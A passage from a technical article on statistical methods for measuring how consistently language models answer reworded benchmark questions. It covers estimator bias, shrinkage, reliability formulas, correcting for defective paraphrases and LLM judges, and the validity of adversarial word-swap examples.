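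*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business software with 20 attempts per task, deliberately uses the shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than m successes, even if the agent sometimes succeeds. That is a fair objection when describing a single task, but it matters little for an average over many tasks, because tasks where the estimate is too high balance the zeros.

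The same formula can be used within a single study, where items usually have different numbers of variants after filtering. In ParaNLU, the average ranged from 7.3 per problem in one dataset to 8.4 in another. The strict test is harder to pass with ten variants than with six, so the evaluator should choose one m for which nearly every item has enough variants. Estimating the result for ten variants from data on five requires an assumption about how θ is distributed. Publishing how many items had each value of k, along with n, would make later comparisons much easier.

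### Why consistency looks too high with few variants

Paraphrastic consistency, 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)], doesn't change with the number of variants, but the obvious estimate of it does. That estimate replaces θ with the observed share p̂ = k/n. Since p̂ has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/n, the average of its square is θ² + θ(1 − θ)/n. Therefore

E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = θ − θ² − θ(1 − θ)/n = θ(1 − θ) · (n − 1)/n.

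The estimate of wording variance is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which makes consistency look too high. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias:

consistency = 1 − 2 · [n/(n − 1)] · average of p̂(1 − p̂).

The corrected figure is the share of pairs of different variants where the model got both right or both wrong. The uncorrected figure also includes each variant paired with itself, and those pairs always agree.

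A model with θ = 0.8 on every item has a true consistency of 0.68. Without the correction, the estimate would average 0.84 with two variants, 0.74 with five and 0.70 with twenty. To correct a published figure, an evaluator can multiply its distance from 1 by n/(n − 1) and subtract the result from 1. Srikanth and colleagues calculated consistency directly from the observed shares, with about eight variants per item. Their figure of 90.1% for RoBERTa on δ-SNLI would become about 88.7%. The correction hardly affects their comparisons between models tested on the same variants, but it would matter in a comparison with a study that used two or three variants per item.

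### The most common answer and two out of three

Without an answer key, evaluators often measure how frequently a model gives its most common answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, divide the count of that answer by the number of variants, for each item and each kind of change. This share is also too high on average, because it credits whichever answer happened to come out ahead. The table shows its average for a model that picks at random on every variant:

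| Variants | Two options (true share 0.50) | Four options (true share 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | – |

A kind of change with three variants will therefore look steadier than an equally disruptive one with ten. Kamal and colleagues report an average of 0.91 for paraphrased instructions and 0.41 for reordered options. This bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but small gaps between kinds of change are meaningful only if each kind has the same number of variants.

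Counting agreeing pairs avoids the problem here too. If answer y appears n_y times among n answers, the share of agreeing pairs is Σ n_y(n_y − 1) / [n(n − 1)]. This estimate is right on average for any n of two or more. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) uses a related measure, Krippendorff's α. Like Fleiss's κ, it corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

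Another common method is to ask each question in three wordings and count it as solved if at least two answers are correct. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, apply this rule to questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and open-ended. An item passes with probability 3θ² − 2θ³:

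| True θ | Passes two of three | Passes three of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 73% |

The rule reduces the effect of an odd wording, which is what Liu and colleagues wanted because they were comparing formats, but it is a poor test of stability. An item that the model gets wrong on two wordings in five will usually pass. The even model would score 87% and the uneven model 82%, although the even model is less consistent. A model that guesses independently each time would pass half of the true-or-false questions.

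### Using the other items to estimate one

Suppose a model answers an item correctly in all five wordings. The raw estimate of θ is 1, which is almost certainly too high if hardly any other item on the benchmark is that stable. *Shrinkage* moves the estimate towards the benchmark average by an amount that depends on how much the items differ.

The usual method for right-or-wrong answers is the *beta-binomial model*. The evaluator first fits a beta distribution to the results for all items. The even model's average accuracy is 0.8, so its total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The corrected wording variance is 0.1455, which leaves a variance of 0.0145 between items, or one-eleventh of the total. In a beta distribution this fraction equals 1/(a + b + 1), so a + b = 10, and the average of 0.8 gives a = 8 and b = 2.

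The item's own answers then update this distribution to Beta(a + k, b + n − k), whose mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

When the even model answers all five wordings of an item correctly, the estimate is 13/15, or 0.87, with one-third of the weight on the item's own score and two-thirds on the benchmark average. For the uneven model, the same five answers give 5.8/6, or 0.97. The chance that θ is at least 0.9 is 42% for the even model and 89% for the uneven one, so a perfect score on five wordings is much stronger evidence of stability for the uneven model.

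Shrunken estimates are better than raw ones on average, but they treat an unusual item as if it were typical. If a benchmark mixes two very different kinds of question, each kind should have its own distribution. The evaluator can check the fit by counting how many items have 0, 1, 2 and so on correct answers and comparing these counts to those the fitted distribution predicts.

The same model can help decide which items to run again. Items with θ near 0.5 are the hardest to measure, and extra runs on items near 0 or 1 are mostly wasted. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first runs every task a few times, fits a beta-binomial model, and then gives more runs to the tasks with the most uncertain outcomes. A task with a perfect record still gets at least one new run.

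Shen and colleagues used each item's first results to decide how many more runs to give it. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, with budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, this reduced the variance of the benchmark average by 13–34% compared with giving every item the same number of runs. They repeated identical prompts, but independent rewordings should behave the same way. Pooling an item's first and later results would slightly bias the estimate, because the first results determine how many later ones there are, so the researchers averaged the two stages with a weight fixed in advance.

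### Sorting items into stable, fragile and undetermined

An evaluator may want to list the items on which users can rely on the model. Suppose an item is "stable" if θ is at least 0.8. Testing one item at the 5% level then requires 14 correct answers out of 14. But if 2,000 items sit just below the threshold, about 88 of them will pass by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by 2,000, which makes even one false label unlikely but raises the requirement to 48 out of 48.

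It is usually more useful to limit the share of labels that are false. The beta-binomial model gives the chance that each item is stable, and the average of the remaining chances over a group of labelled items is the expected share of false labels. For the uneven model with ten variants per item, the results are:

| Correct out of ten | Items per 1,000 | Chance that θ is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
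| 10 | 538 | 99% |
| 9 | 110 | 85% |
| 8 | 67 | 56% |
| 7 | 51 | 27% |
| 6 | 42 | 10% |
| 5 or fewer | 193 | under 3% |

To keep false labels below 5%, the evaluator labels items as stable starting with those that have the most correct answers. The items with nine or ten correct answers give about 650 stable labels, of which about 3% are expected to be wrong. The evaluator stops at nine because including items with eight would raise the error rate to 7%. Starting from the fewest correct answers in the same way gives about 235 fragile items, with six or fewer correct. The remaining 120 or so are undetermined and can be tested on more variants. Items with no correct answers, about 34 in every 1,000, should have a separate label, since the model is consistently wrong on them rather than fragile.

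The 5% limit applies to the list as a whole. An item with nine correct answers still has a 15% chance of being mislabelled, so judging a particular item requires that item's own probability.

For the even model, ten variants would be too few to label any item stable. A result of ten out of ten would still leave an 8% chance that θ is below 0.8, and an item would need 13 out of 13 for that label.

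These probabilities depend on the fitted beta distribution. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false labels without assuming any distribution of θ. It sorts the items from lowest p-value to highest, where the p-value is the chance of a result at least as good if θ were only 0.8. It then finds the last item whose p-value is no more than 5% times its position in the list divided by the number of items, and labels that item and all those before it stable. With 20 variants, a perfect score has a p-value of 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, so the perfect items are labelled stable only if they make up at least 23% of the benchmark. With 14 variants, they would have to make up 88%.

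### How many prompt versions a benchmark average needs

ReliableEval, the method that Lior and colleagues propose, estimates how many times to rerun a benchmark with different prompts. It has four steps:

1. Choose a margin of error and a confidence level. They suggest 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, and 0.9.
2. List the changes that keep the meaning. For multiple-choice questions they vary the instruction, the order of the options, the option labels and the separators between options. Each *resampling* is a run of the benchmark with randomly chosen settings.
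3. Run one reference model on a large pool of 100 resamplings, and treat the pool's average as the truth. For each smaller number n, draw many subsets of n resamplings and record how far each subset's average falls from the pool's. The answer, n*, is the smallest n for which almost all the subsets fall within the margin.
4. Run every model on n* resamplings and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

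They used Llama-3.3-70B as the reference and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The number of resamplings needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheaper model may give a safe estimate of how many a more expensive one needs.

The answer applies to the benchmark average, not to individual items. Each resampling of MMLU averages 5,700 answers, so changes on different questions largely cancel. If wording affected each item independently and as much as it does for the even model, accuracy would vary between resamplings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and one resampling would be enough. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the same instability would give a standard deviation of 2.7 points and require 20 resamplings. Either number of resamplings would reveal little about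 one question, since even 20 correct answers out of 20 show only that θ is at least 0.86. Lior and colleagues left the effect of benchmark size to future work.

Treating the pool as the truth makes n* too small. A subset of 50 resamplings makes up half of the pool of 100, so it looks closer to the truth than it is, and a subset of 100 appears to have no error. n* can therefore never exceed 100. The apparent variance is the true variance multiplied by 1 − n/100, and dividing n* by 1 − n*/100 corrects for this. For example, an n* of 50 becomes 100, and an n* of 80 becomes 400.

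A second detail works in the opposite direction. The method uses the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the errors, but it has already removed their signs. Only 5% of subsets exceed the upper end, so the real confidence level is 0.95. The two effects nearly cancel when scores vary little between resamplings, but not when they vary a lot:

| Standard deviation between resamplings | Needed for ±1 point with confidence 0.9 | ReliableEval's answer |
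|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 25 | 26 |
| 6 points | 98 | 59 |
| 10 points | 271 | 80 |

(These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

Lior and colleagues apply the same margin of 0.01 to the variance of the scores, where it barely constrains the estimate. A standard deviation of 5 points is a variance of only 0.0025, so even an estimate of zero would fall within the margin. The evaluator needs a separate target to get a useful estimate of the spread. With 20 resamplings, the standard error of the standard deviation is about 16% of its value.

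The SimpleQA results also mix the effect of wording with the effect of question selection, because each resampling used a new random selection of 1,000 questions out of about 4,000. For a model with 40% accuracy, measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points across resamplings even if wording had no effect.

### How reliably does one prompt show which items are hard?

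Evaluators sometimes use a model's results to find its difficult items, for example to study them or to build a harder test. *Reliability* is the share of the observed differences between items that would reappear with a fresh set of variants. With one variant per item, it is

ρ₁ = Var(θ) / [Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]],

which is 1 minus the proportion of variance due to wording. The even model has ρ₁ = 0.09 and the uneven model 0.5.

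Averaging over n variants leaves the differences between items unchanged but divides the wording variance by n. Replacing E[θ(1 − θ)] with E[θ(1 − θ)]/n and simplifying gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which two psychologists published separately in 1910:

ρₙ = nρ₁ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ₁].

Li and Ni measured this for 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters, on the same ARC-Easy questions as their comparison of worked examples. Counting the runs with and without worked examples together gives 32 configurations per model. One configuration had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. The average of all 32 reached at least 0.85 for every model above chance, but only about 0.55 for the two that were near chance. In this selection, the columns for 5 and 10 configurations come from the Spearman–Brown formula:

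| Model | Accuracy | 1 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 61% | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 25% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

A list of the hardest items from one run therefore includes some that happened to be paired with an unhelpful prompt. The formula also gives the number of variants needed for a chosen reliability. A reliability of 0.9 requires five variants for Qwen2.5-7B, 16 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 51 for Llama-3.2-1B.

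The figures for 32 configurations are probably too high as a guide to new wordings. The configurations share only four instruction wordings, so they are not independent draws. They also combine results with and without worked examples, which Li and Ni elsewhere recommend keeping apart. Combining them lowers the one-configuration figures, particularly for the Llama models. Li and Ni checked their estimates of ρ₁ by fitting a beta-binomial model to the same data, and the two estimates were within 0.05 of each other for 14 of the 15 language models. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy falls sharply with the worked examples.

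Reliability also doesn't measure stability. A model with θ = 0.95 on every item is quite stable, but its reliability is zero because θ doesn't vary between items.

For a fixed total number of runs, using about 1 + 1/ρ₁ variants per item gives the most precise estimate of reliability. This rule is exact for bell-shaped scores and approximate for right-or-wrong ones. It gives two or three variants for Qwen2.5-7B, about eight for Llama-3.2-1B and twelve for the even model. Measuring how θ varies therefore takes several variants per item, but rarely dozens.

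### Resampling whole items

Corrected consistency and strict accuracy have no simple formula for their standard errors, so evaluators usually use the bootstrap. They draw N items at random with replacement, keeping all the variants of each item together, then recalculate the measure and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The bootstrap is unreliable for one item with five answers but works well for a benchmark with hundreds of items. Li and Ni resampled items 2,000 times and got an interval of 0.35 to 0.37 for Qwen2.5-0.5B's one-configuration reliability.

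Resampling individual answers would make the interval too narrow, because it treats ten answers to one question as ten separate questions. For the uneven model on 1,000 items with ten variants each, the standard error of average accuracy would be 0.4 points instead of the correct 0.9. Barrie and colleagues resample annotation records, with up to 30 runs for each of up to 500 texts. If the claim is meant to cover new texts too, resampling whole texts would be safer.

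Resampling the variants within each item also makes consistency look too high, because it puts copies of the same variant in the set, and copies always agree. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same resampled items for both, so that an unusually hard selection affects them equally.

Resampling items gives no information about prompts outside the test. Li and Ni calculated a range of possible ranks for each model from two of their four instruction wordings, then checked the ranges on the other two. The ranges contained every model's rank in at most two of the six ways of splitting the wordings. Claims about individual pairs of models held up much better, with only 34 of 1,324 reversing on the held-out wordings.

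### Estimating 100 templates for the price of two

When the variants are prompt templates that every item shares, the evaluator can skip most of the combinations and predict their results. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, call their method PromptEval. In its simplest form, the chance that template i produces a correct answer to item j is

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(tᵢ − dⱼ))],

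where tᵢ is how helpful the template is and dⱼ is how difficult the item is. Exam statisticians know this as the *Rasch model*.

PromptEval runs a small sample of template-item combinations. At each step it takes one of the templates with the fewest results so far and pairs it with one of the items with the fewest, so that the results are spread evenly across templates and items. It then estimates all the t and d values, fills in the missing results with predicted probabilities, and calculates each template's accuracy. This gives the full distribution of accuracy over templates, including the median and the weakest 5%. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, such as line breaks, to predict how helpful it is.

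On MMLU, the method estimated this distribution for 100 templates using about as many evaluations as running the benchmark twice. Using 200 results per subject, less than 1% of all combinations of template and question, it could estimate the median accurately, but estimates for the best and worst templates required more results. Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on 15 models. Averaged over all 57 subjects, accuracy changed little from template to template, and Llama-3-70B ranked first with every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points for most models.

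PromptEval works well for estimating how much a benchmark score depends on the template, but it can't identify fragile items. An average MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so 200 results give most items one answer or none. The formula also assumes that a helpful template helps every item by the same amount on the log-odds scale. It has no term for an item that fails under one particular wording, so two equally difficult items always get the same predicted θ. Finding fragile items still requires testing several variants of each item.

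## How defective rewordings distort robust accuracy

Each extra variant raises the chance of including a defective one. Strict accuracy, the usual form of robust accuracy, is distorted most, because a single defective variant can cause an item to be marked as failed even though the model answers every valid variant correctly. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that a manual check of its data found paraphrases that added or dropped information, even after automatic cleaning and retries. Some of the brittleness it measured may therefore come from errors in the paraphrases rather than from the tested model.

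### What a few defects do to the scores

Let e be the share of variants that are defective, and r the chance that the model's answer to a defective variant still counts as correct. Then

observed θ = (1 − e)θ + er.

The error is e(r − θ), so defects lower the score when r is below θ and raise it when r is above. The value of r depends on the type of defect:

| Defect | Likely r |
|---|---|
| Asks for something else ("In which city did Marie Curie run her laboratory?") | Near 0 |
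| Garbles a question with four options | About 0.25 |
| Garbles a yes-or-no question | About 0.5 |
| Gives the answer away | Near 1 |

With e = 0.04 and r = 0, a perfectly stable model has an average accuracy of 96%, which is only slightly misleading. If the defects are independent, its strict accuracy over n variants is 0.96ⁿ, which is 82% for five variants, 66% for ten and 44% for twenty.

When r = 0, defective variants multiply every model's strict accuracy by the same factor, (1 − e)ⁿ, so models tested on the same variants keep their order. With ten variants, the uneven model from the previous section would fall from 54% to 36%. The order can change if r differs between models. A weak model can gain marks on a defective variant by guessing, while a strong model loses marks by correctly answering the question as reworded.

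Bentham and Srikumar tested models on three rewordings of each question, one from each of three generators. When they audited a sample from each generator, 96%, 62% and 78% of the rewordings had kept the meaning. If the faults were independent and always led to a wrong mark, a perfectly stable model would be marked right on all three rewordings for only 46% of questions. The real figure would be somewhat higher, since some altered questions keep the same answer.

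### Where the defects fall

Defects are rarely independent. A question with many conditions is easy to reword wrongly, so its variants may contain several faults while those of a simple question contain none. The table shows the strict accuracy of a perfectly stable model when 4% of all variants are defective and r = 0:

| Where the defects are | 5 variants | 10 variants | 20 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
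| Spread at random over all items | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| In 20% of items, affecting a fifth of their variants | 87% | 82% | 80% |
| In 10% of items, affecting two-fifths of their variants | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| In 4% of items, affecting every variant | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Average accuracy is 96% in every row. Defects lower strict accuracy less when they cluster in a few items, and adding variants soon stops lowering it further.

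Defects lower strict accuracy more when they are spread evenly across items than when they fall at random. Suppose an evaluator applies 25 different transformations to every item, and a bug ruins one of them. Only 4% of the variants are defective, but every item has exactly one, so a perfectly stable model gets a strict accuracy of zero. If the same share of defects fell at random, the model would score about 36%. Tran guards against this by measuring how well each of the tool's 68 transformations preserves meaning, and this check exposed two faults in the tool's code.

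The defective variants in Faghih and colleagues' GSM8K results were probably clustered in certain questions. The fall in average accuracy suggests that about 6% of the variants were unanswerable. If those defects had been independent, no model could have scored above about 60% on the strict test, but GPT-4.1 scored 70%.

### Why failures contain so many defects

A defective variant is far more likely than a valid one to produce a wrong answer, so defects make up a larger share of the failures than of the whole set:

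defective share of failures = e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − θ)].

With e = 0.04 and r = 0:

| True θ | Share of failures that come from defective variants |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 81% |

As models improve, a larger share of their failures comes from defective rewordings rather than from their own errors, so a set of variants that was good enough for testing weak models may be useless for strong ones.

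Ordinary benchmark questions show the same pattern. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the failures. The researchers removed or corrected about 9% of a sample of 300 GSM8K questions.

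Some real failures remained after the cleaning. On most of the benchmarks, none of the models (all from January 2025 or earlier) reached 100%. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss the last few failures as noise without reading them.

### Correcting for a known defect rate

Solving the error model for θ gives

θ = (observed θ − er) / (1 − e).

An observed average of 0.912 with e = 0.04 and r = 0 is 0.95 after correction. For strict accuracy with independent defects and r = 0, the evaluator divides by (1 − e)ⁿ. Consistency needs no separate formula, because the chance that two variants are both correct is strict accuracy with n = 2. The evaluator can correct this value and average accuracy separately, then combine the two corrected values.

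In practice, e comes from an audit, and small errors in it grow quickly with n. If an audit finds 96% of variants valid, a perfectly stable model could have any strict accuracy in these ranges:

| Variants audited | 5 per item | 10 per item | 20 per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49–95% | 24–89% | 6–80% |
| 500 | 73–88% | 53–77% | 28–59% |

(The ranges come from the 95% Wilson interval for the share of valid variants.)

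Suppose a model scores 66% on the strict test with ten variants. After an audit of 50 variants, the corrected score could be anything from 74% to 100%, so the audit can't show whether the model is fragile.

The correction also fails when defects are concentrated in a few items. If one item in ten has defects in two-fifths of its variants, a perfectly stable model scores 90%, and dividing by 0.96¹⁰ raises that to 135%. A score above 100% is clearly wrong, but a moderate overcorrection would go unnoticed.

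### Reading the failures

It is usually better to find and remove the defective variants. Defects are concentrated among the variants the model fails, so reviewers should spend most of their reading on those.

Suppose a test has 10,000 variants, and the model gets 9,220 right and 780 wrong. Readers check 200 of each and find two defective variants among the right answers and 77 among the wrong ones. If the same rates hold throughout each group, about 9,128 right answers and 480 wrong ones are on valid variants, so the model's average accuracy on valid variants is 95%, compared with a raw score of 92.2%.

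Reading only the failures would have given almost the same result here, but the readers would know that the model had failed on every variant they read. If they wrongly blame the rewording for a fifth of the real failures, the estimate rises to 96%. When readers judge a blind mixture of right and wrong answers, excess strictness removes both in equal proportion and leaves the estimate unchanged. Reading the right answers also catches variants that give the answer away. Vendrow and colleagues call their count of faulty questions a lower bound for a related reason, since every model might interpret an ambiguous question the way the answer key does.

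To correct strict accuracy for defective variants, readers must review every item that failed, but not every variant the model got wrong. They can stop at the first valid variant it got wrong, because that alone makes the item fail. After removing the defective variants, the evaluator should recalculate strict accuracy with the same number of variants for every item, as after any other filtering.

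### Using a judge with measured error rates

An LLM judge can check all 10,000 variants, but it makes mistakes of its own. If it flags a share s of the defective variants and a share f of the valid ones, the share it flags overall is p = se + f(1 − e), which gives

e = (p − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen estimator* and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers.

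The hypothetical judge in the section on checking meaning caught 34% of defective variants and wrongly rejected 1.4% of valid ones. If it flags 6% of a new set, the estimated defect rate is 14%. That estimate rises to 19% if the judge actually catches only 25% of defects, and falls to 11% if it catches 45%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one example from the paper, narrowing this interval to 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled cases, even if the judge has labelled an unlimited number. An interval that wide would not distinguish a defect rate of 1% from one of 10%.

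The formula fails when a judge misses almost all defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, a judge reported no defects in one batch of conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23. For that batch, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less.

A judge's error rates measured on one set of answers may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, using a judge that was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates reversed the result, and the confidence interval made the wrong result look conclusive. An evaluator who measures a judge's error rates on one generator's paraphrases and applies them to another's could be misled in the same way.

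Fiedler found a different estimator, PPI++, more dependable when the judge is poor. Applied to variants, it starts from the human audit and makes a limited adjustment:

e = defect rate in the audit + λ × (share flagged in the whole set − share flagged in the audit).

The weight λ is small when the judge's verdicts poorly predict the human ones, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate. If people find 4% of an audited sample defective, the judge flags 5% of that sample and 6% of the whole set, and λ is 0.5, the estimated defect rate is 4% + 0.5 × (6% − 5%) = 4.5%.

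The interval should allow for clustering, whichever formula the evaluator uses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a judge's count of overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers. For its interval, it resamples whole papers and redraws the judge's error rates each time. A stability test would resample whole items instead of whole papers.

### Allowing one failure

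An evaluator who can't read the failures can make the test more forgiving. With ten variants, e = 0.04 and r = 0, items pass at these rates:

| True θ | All ten correct | At least nine correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 29% |

Allowing one failure rescues most of the perfectly stable items, but it also passes four times as many items with θ = 0.8. Using more variants reduces this problem. With twenty variants and two failures allowed, 96% of the perfectly stable items pass, but only 12% of those with θ = 0.8 do. This works only if defects are scattered across items, and it doesn't help an item with four defective variants out of ten.

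### How a search for failures collects defects

Some studies search for rewordings that break a model instead of sampling them. Suppose a program tries 100 rewordings of each item that have passed its meaning check, and each has a 1% chance of being defective. The chance that an item has at least one defective rewording is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If defective rewordings always produce a wrong answer, the program will report that it broke a perfectly stable model on 63% of items, when all of those failures came from defective rewordings.

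Researchers encountered this problem with the text classifiers that preceded today's chatbots. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. TextFooler turned a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its verdict from positive to negative, as a human reader might.

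Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
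|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

On two further datasets, the attack's success rate also fell from about 95% to below 15%. Most of the apparent fragility therefore depended on loose constraints. The fall doesn't exactly measure the share of defective rewordings, because strict thresholds also exclude valid rewordings that might have fooled the classifier. Removing only the threshold on the similarity of swapped words raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker had little effect.

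Loose constraints had also distorted the comparison between the two programs. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's was slightly more successful than TextFooler's, although TextFooler's reported success rate had been higher.

### The "around 90%" figure

A year later, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Their abstract states that around 90% of the resulting examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The appendix gives the reasons for each rejection, and most had nothing to do with people. These are averages over five attacks that change individual words, as percentages of all the examples except in the last column:

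| Task | Did not fool the other models | Changed too many words | Rejected by people | Rejected, as a share of those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 62 | 16 | 12 | 53% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 41 | 39 | 14 | 71% |
| Inference (RTE) | 56 | 21 | 13 | 58% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 64 | 19 | 13 | 70% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 51 | 34 | 10 | 68% |

The first filter kept an example only if it fooled all three models used to build the benchmark. An example that fools only one model is, if anything, more likely to be valid, since a real change of meaning should affect all three. The evidence therefore supports a figure of roughly 50–70% among the examples that people saw, but we can infer little about the rest.

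Even that range overestimates how many examples changed meaning. An example was kept only if at least four of five annotators chose the original answer. On unaltered MNLI questions, individual annotators were right about 80% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, the rule would reject about a quarter of valid questions. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), describes the invalid examples more cautiously as "a significant portion".

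Newer attacks use fluent paraphrases, but the selection problem remains. For each query, Zinkovich and colleagues kept the most damaging paraphrase that passed their automatic check. These paraphrases reduced one image model's accuracy by at least 10% of its original score on 69% of queries. But in their hand-labelled sample, only 67% of the paraphrases that passed the check were valid. If the same share of the successful paraphrases were valid, the success rate would fall from 69% to about 46%. The valid share is probably even lower among the successful paraphrases, because the attack selects the most damaging ones.

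The generator that Yu and colleagues trained to find failures carries the same risk, because training rewards any paraphrase that passes the meaning check and produces a wrong answer, including one that subtly changes the meaning. People should therefore read a sample of the final, successful paraphrases, since their defect rate can't be inferred from the rate among all candidates.

### Errors that make models look more stable

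Evaluators can overcorrect for defects by deleting every variant that a strong reference model gets wrong. This removes many defective variants, but also valid wordings that are hard for models. If the reference model and the tested model each fail on 10% of valid variants, with half of those failures on the same variants, the deletion raises the tested model's apparent θ from 0.90 to 0.94 and its strict accuracy with ten variants from 35% to 56%.

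Over-strict filters have a similar effect. Suppose that 70% of a variant population is conventional wording, on which a model is right 98% of the time, and 30% is unusual wording, on which it is right 80% of the time. The model's θ is 0.926. A filter that accepts 95% of the conventional variants and half of the unusual ones would raise the estimate to 0.947, even if it accepted no defective variants.

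If 10% of the variants give the answer away, an item with θ = 0.6 appears to have θ = 0.64. The risk is greatest when the generator can see the answer. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) gave two paraphrasing models the question, the options and the correct answer so that they would understand the exact decision. The models were told to change only the wording of the question, but a model that has been given the answer may still choose words that point to it. Evaluators can test for this by generating some variants without showing the generator the answer and comparing the scores.

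As evidence that the paraphrases were good, Choi reports that a model had similar accuracy on them and on the original questions. This is a sensible check for a large defect rate, but it would miss defects that cancel out, with paraphrases that leak the answer raising accuracy and misleading ones lowering it.

### Benchmarks that keep only inconsistent items

RoParQ is also an example of selecting items instead of variants. Choi put each multiple-choice question in three wordings (the original and the two paraphrases) and shuffled the options eight ways. Llama-3.1-8B then answered all 24 versions. Choi kept a question only if the model was right under every shuffle for one or two of the wordings, but not for all three or for none:

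| Source | Questions tested | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3,899 | 707 (18%) |
| ARC | 2,174 | 344 (16%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 6,995 | 2,083 (30%) |
| MathQA | 18,542 | 7,140 (39%) |

This is a reasonable way to build training data or a hard test, which is what Choi wanted, but the scores describe only the selected third of the questions. Estimating another model's stability on the full benchmarks would also require a random sample of the discarded questions.

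Selecting questions that a model answers inconsistently also makes that model look worse than others. Llama-3.1-8B was the least consistent of ten models on both halves of RoParQ, even behind Mistral-7B, which was much less accurate. This result was almost inevitable because Choi chose the questions for Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistency on them.

Llama had the most room to improve because its answers were used to select the benchmark questions. Choi measures inconsistency by how much a model's accuracy varies across the three wordings. After fine-tuning, that variation fell by about 26% for Llama on the general-knowledge questions, compared with 12% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Qwen3-4B. Part of Llama's larger gain is probably *regression to the mean*, since almost any change to the model would disturb the pattern of answers used for selection. Evaluators can avoid this by selecting questions with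 one set of variants and measuring stability with a fresh set.

Finally, a defective paraphrase can make a question look inconsistent and so get it selected for the benchmark. If 4% of the paraphrases were defective, about 8% of questions would have at least one. If Choi's rule kept all of these questions, they would make up about a quarter of the benchmark and half of its ARC questions. The true share would be lower, because the rule would still exclude some of them, but well above 8%.

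### Wrong answers copied into every variant

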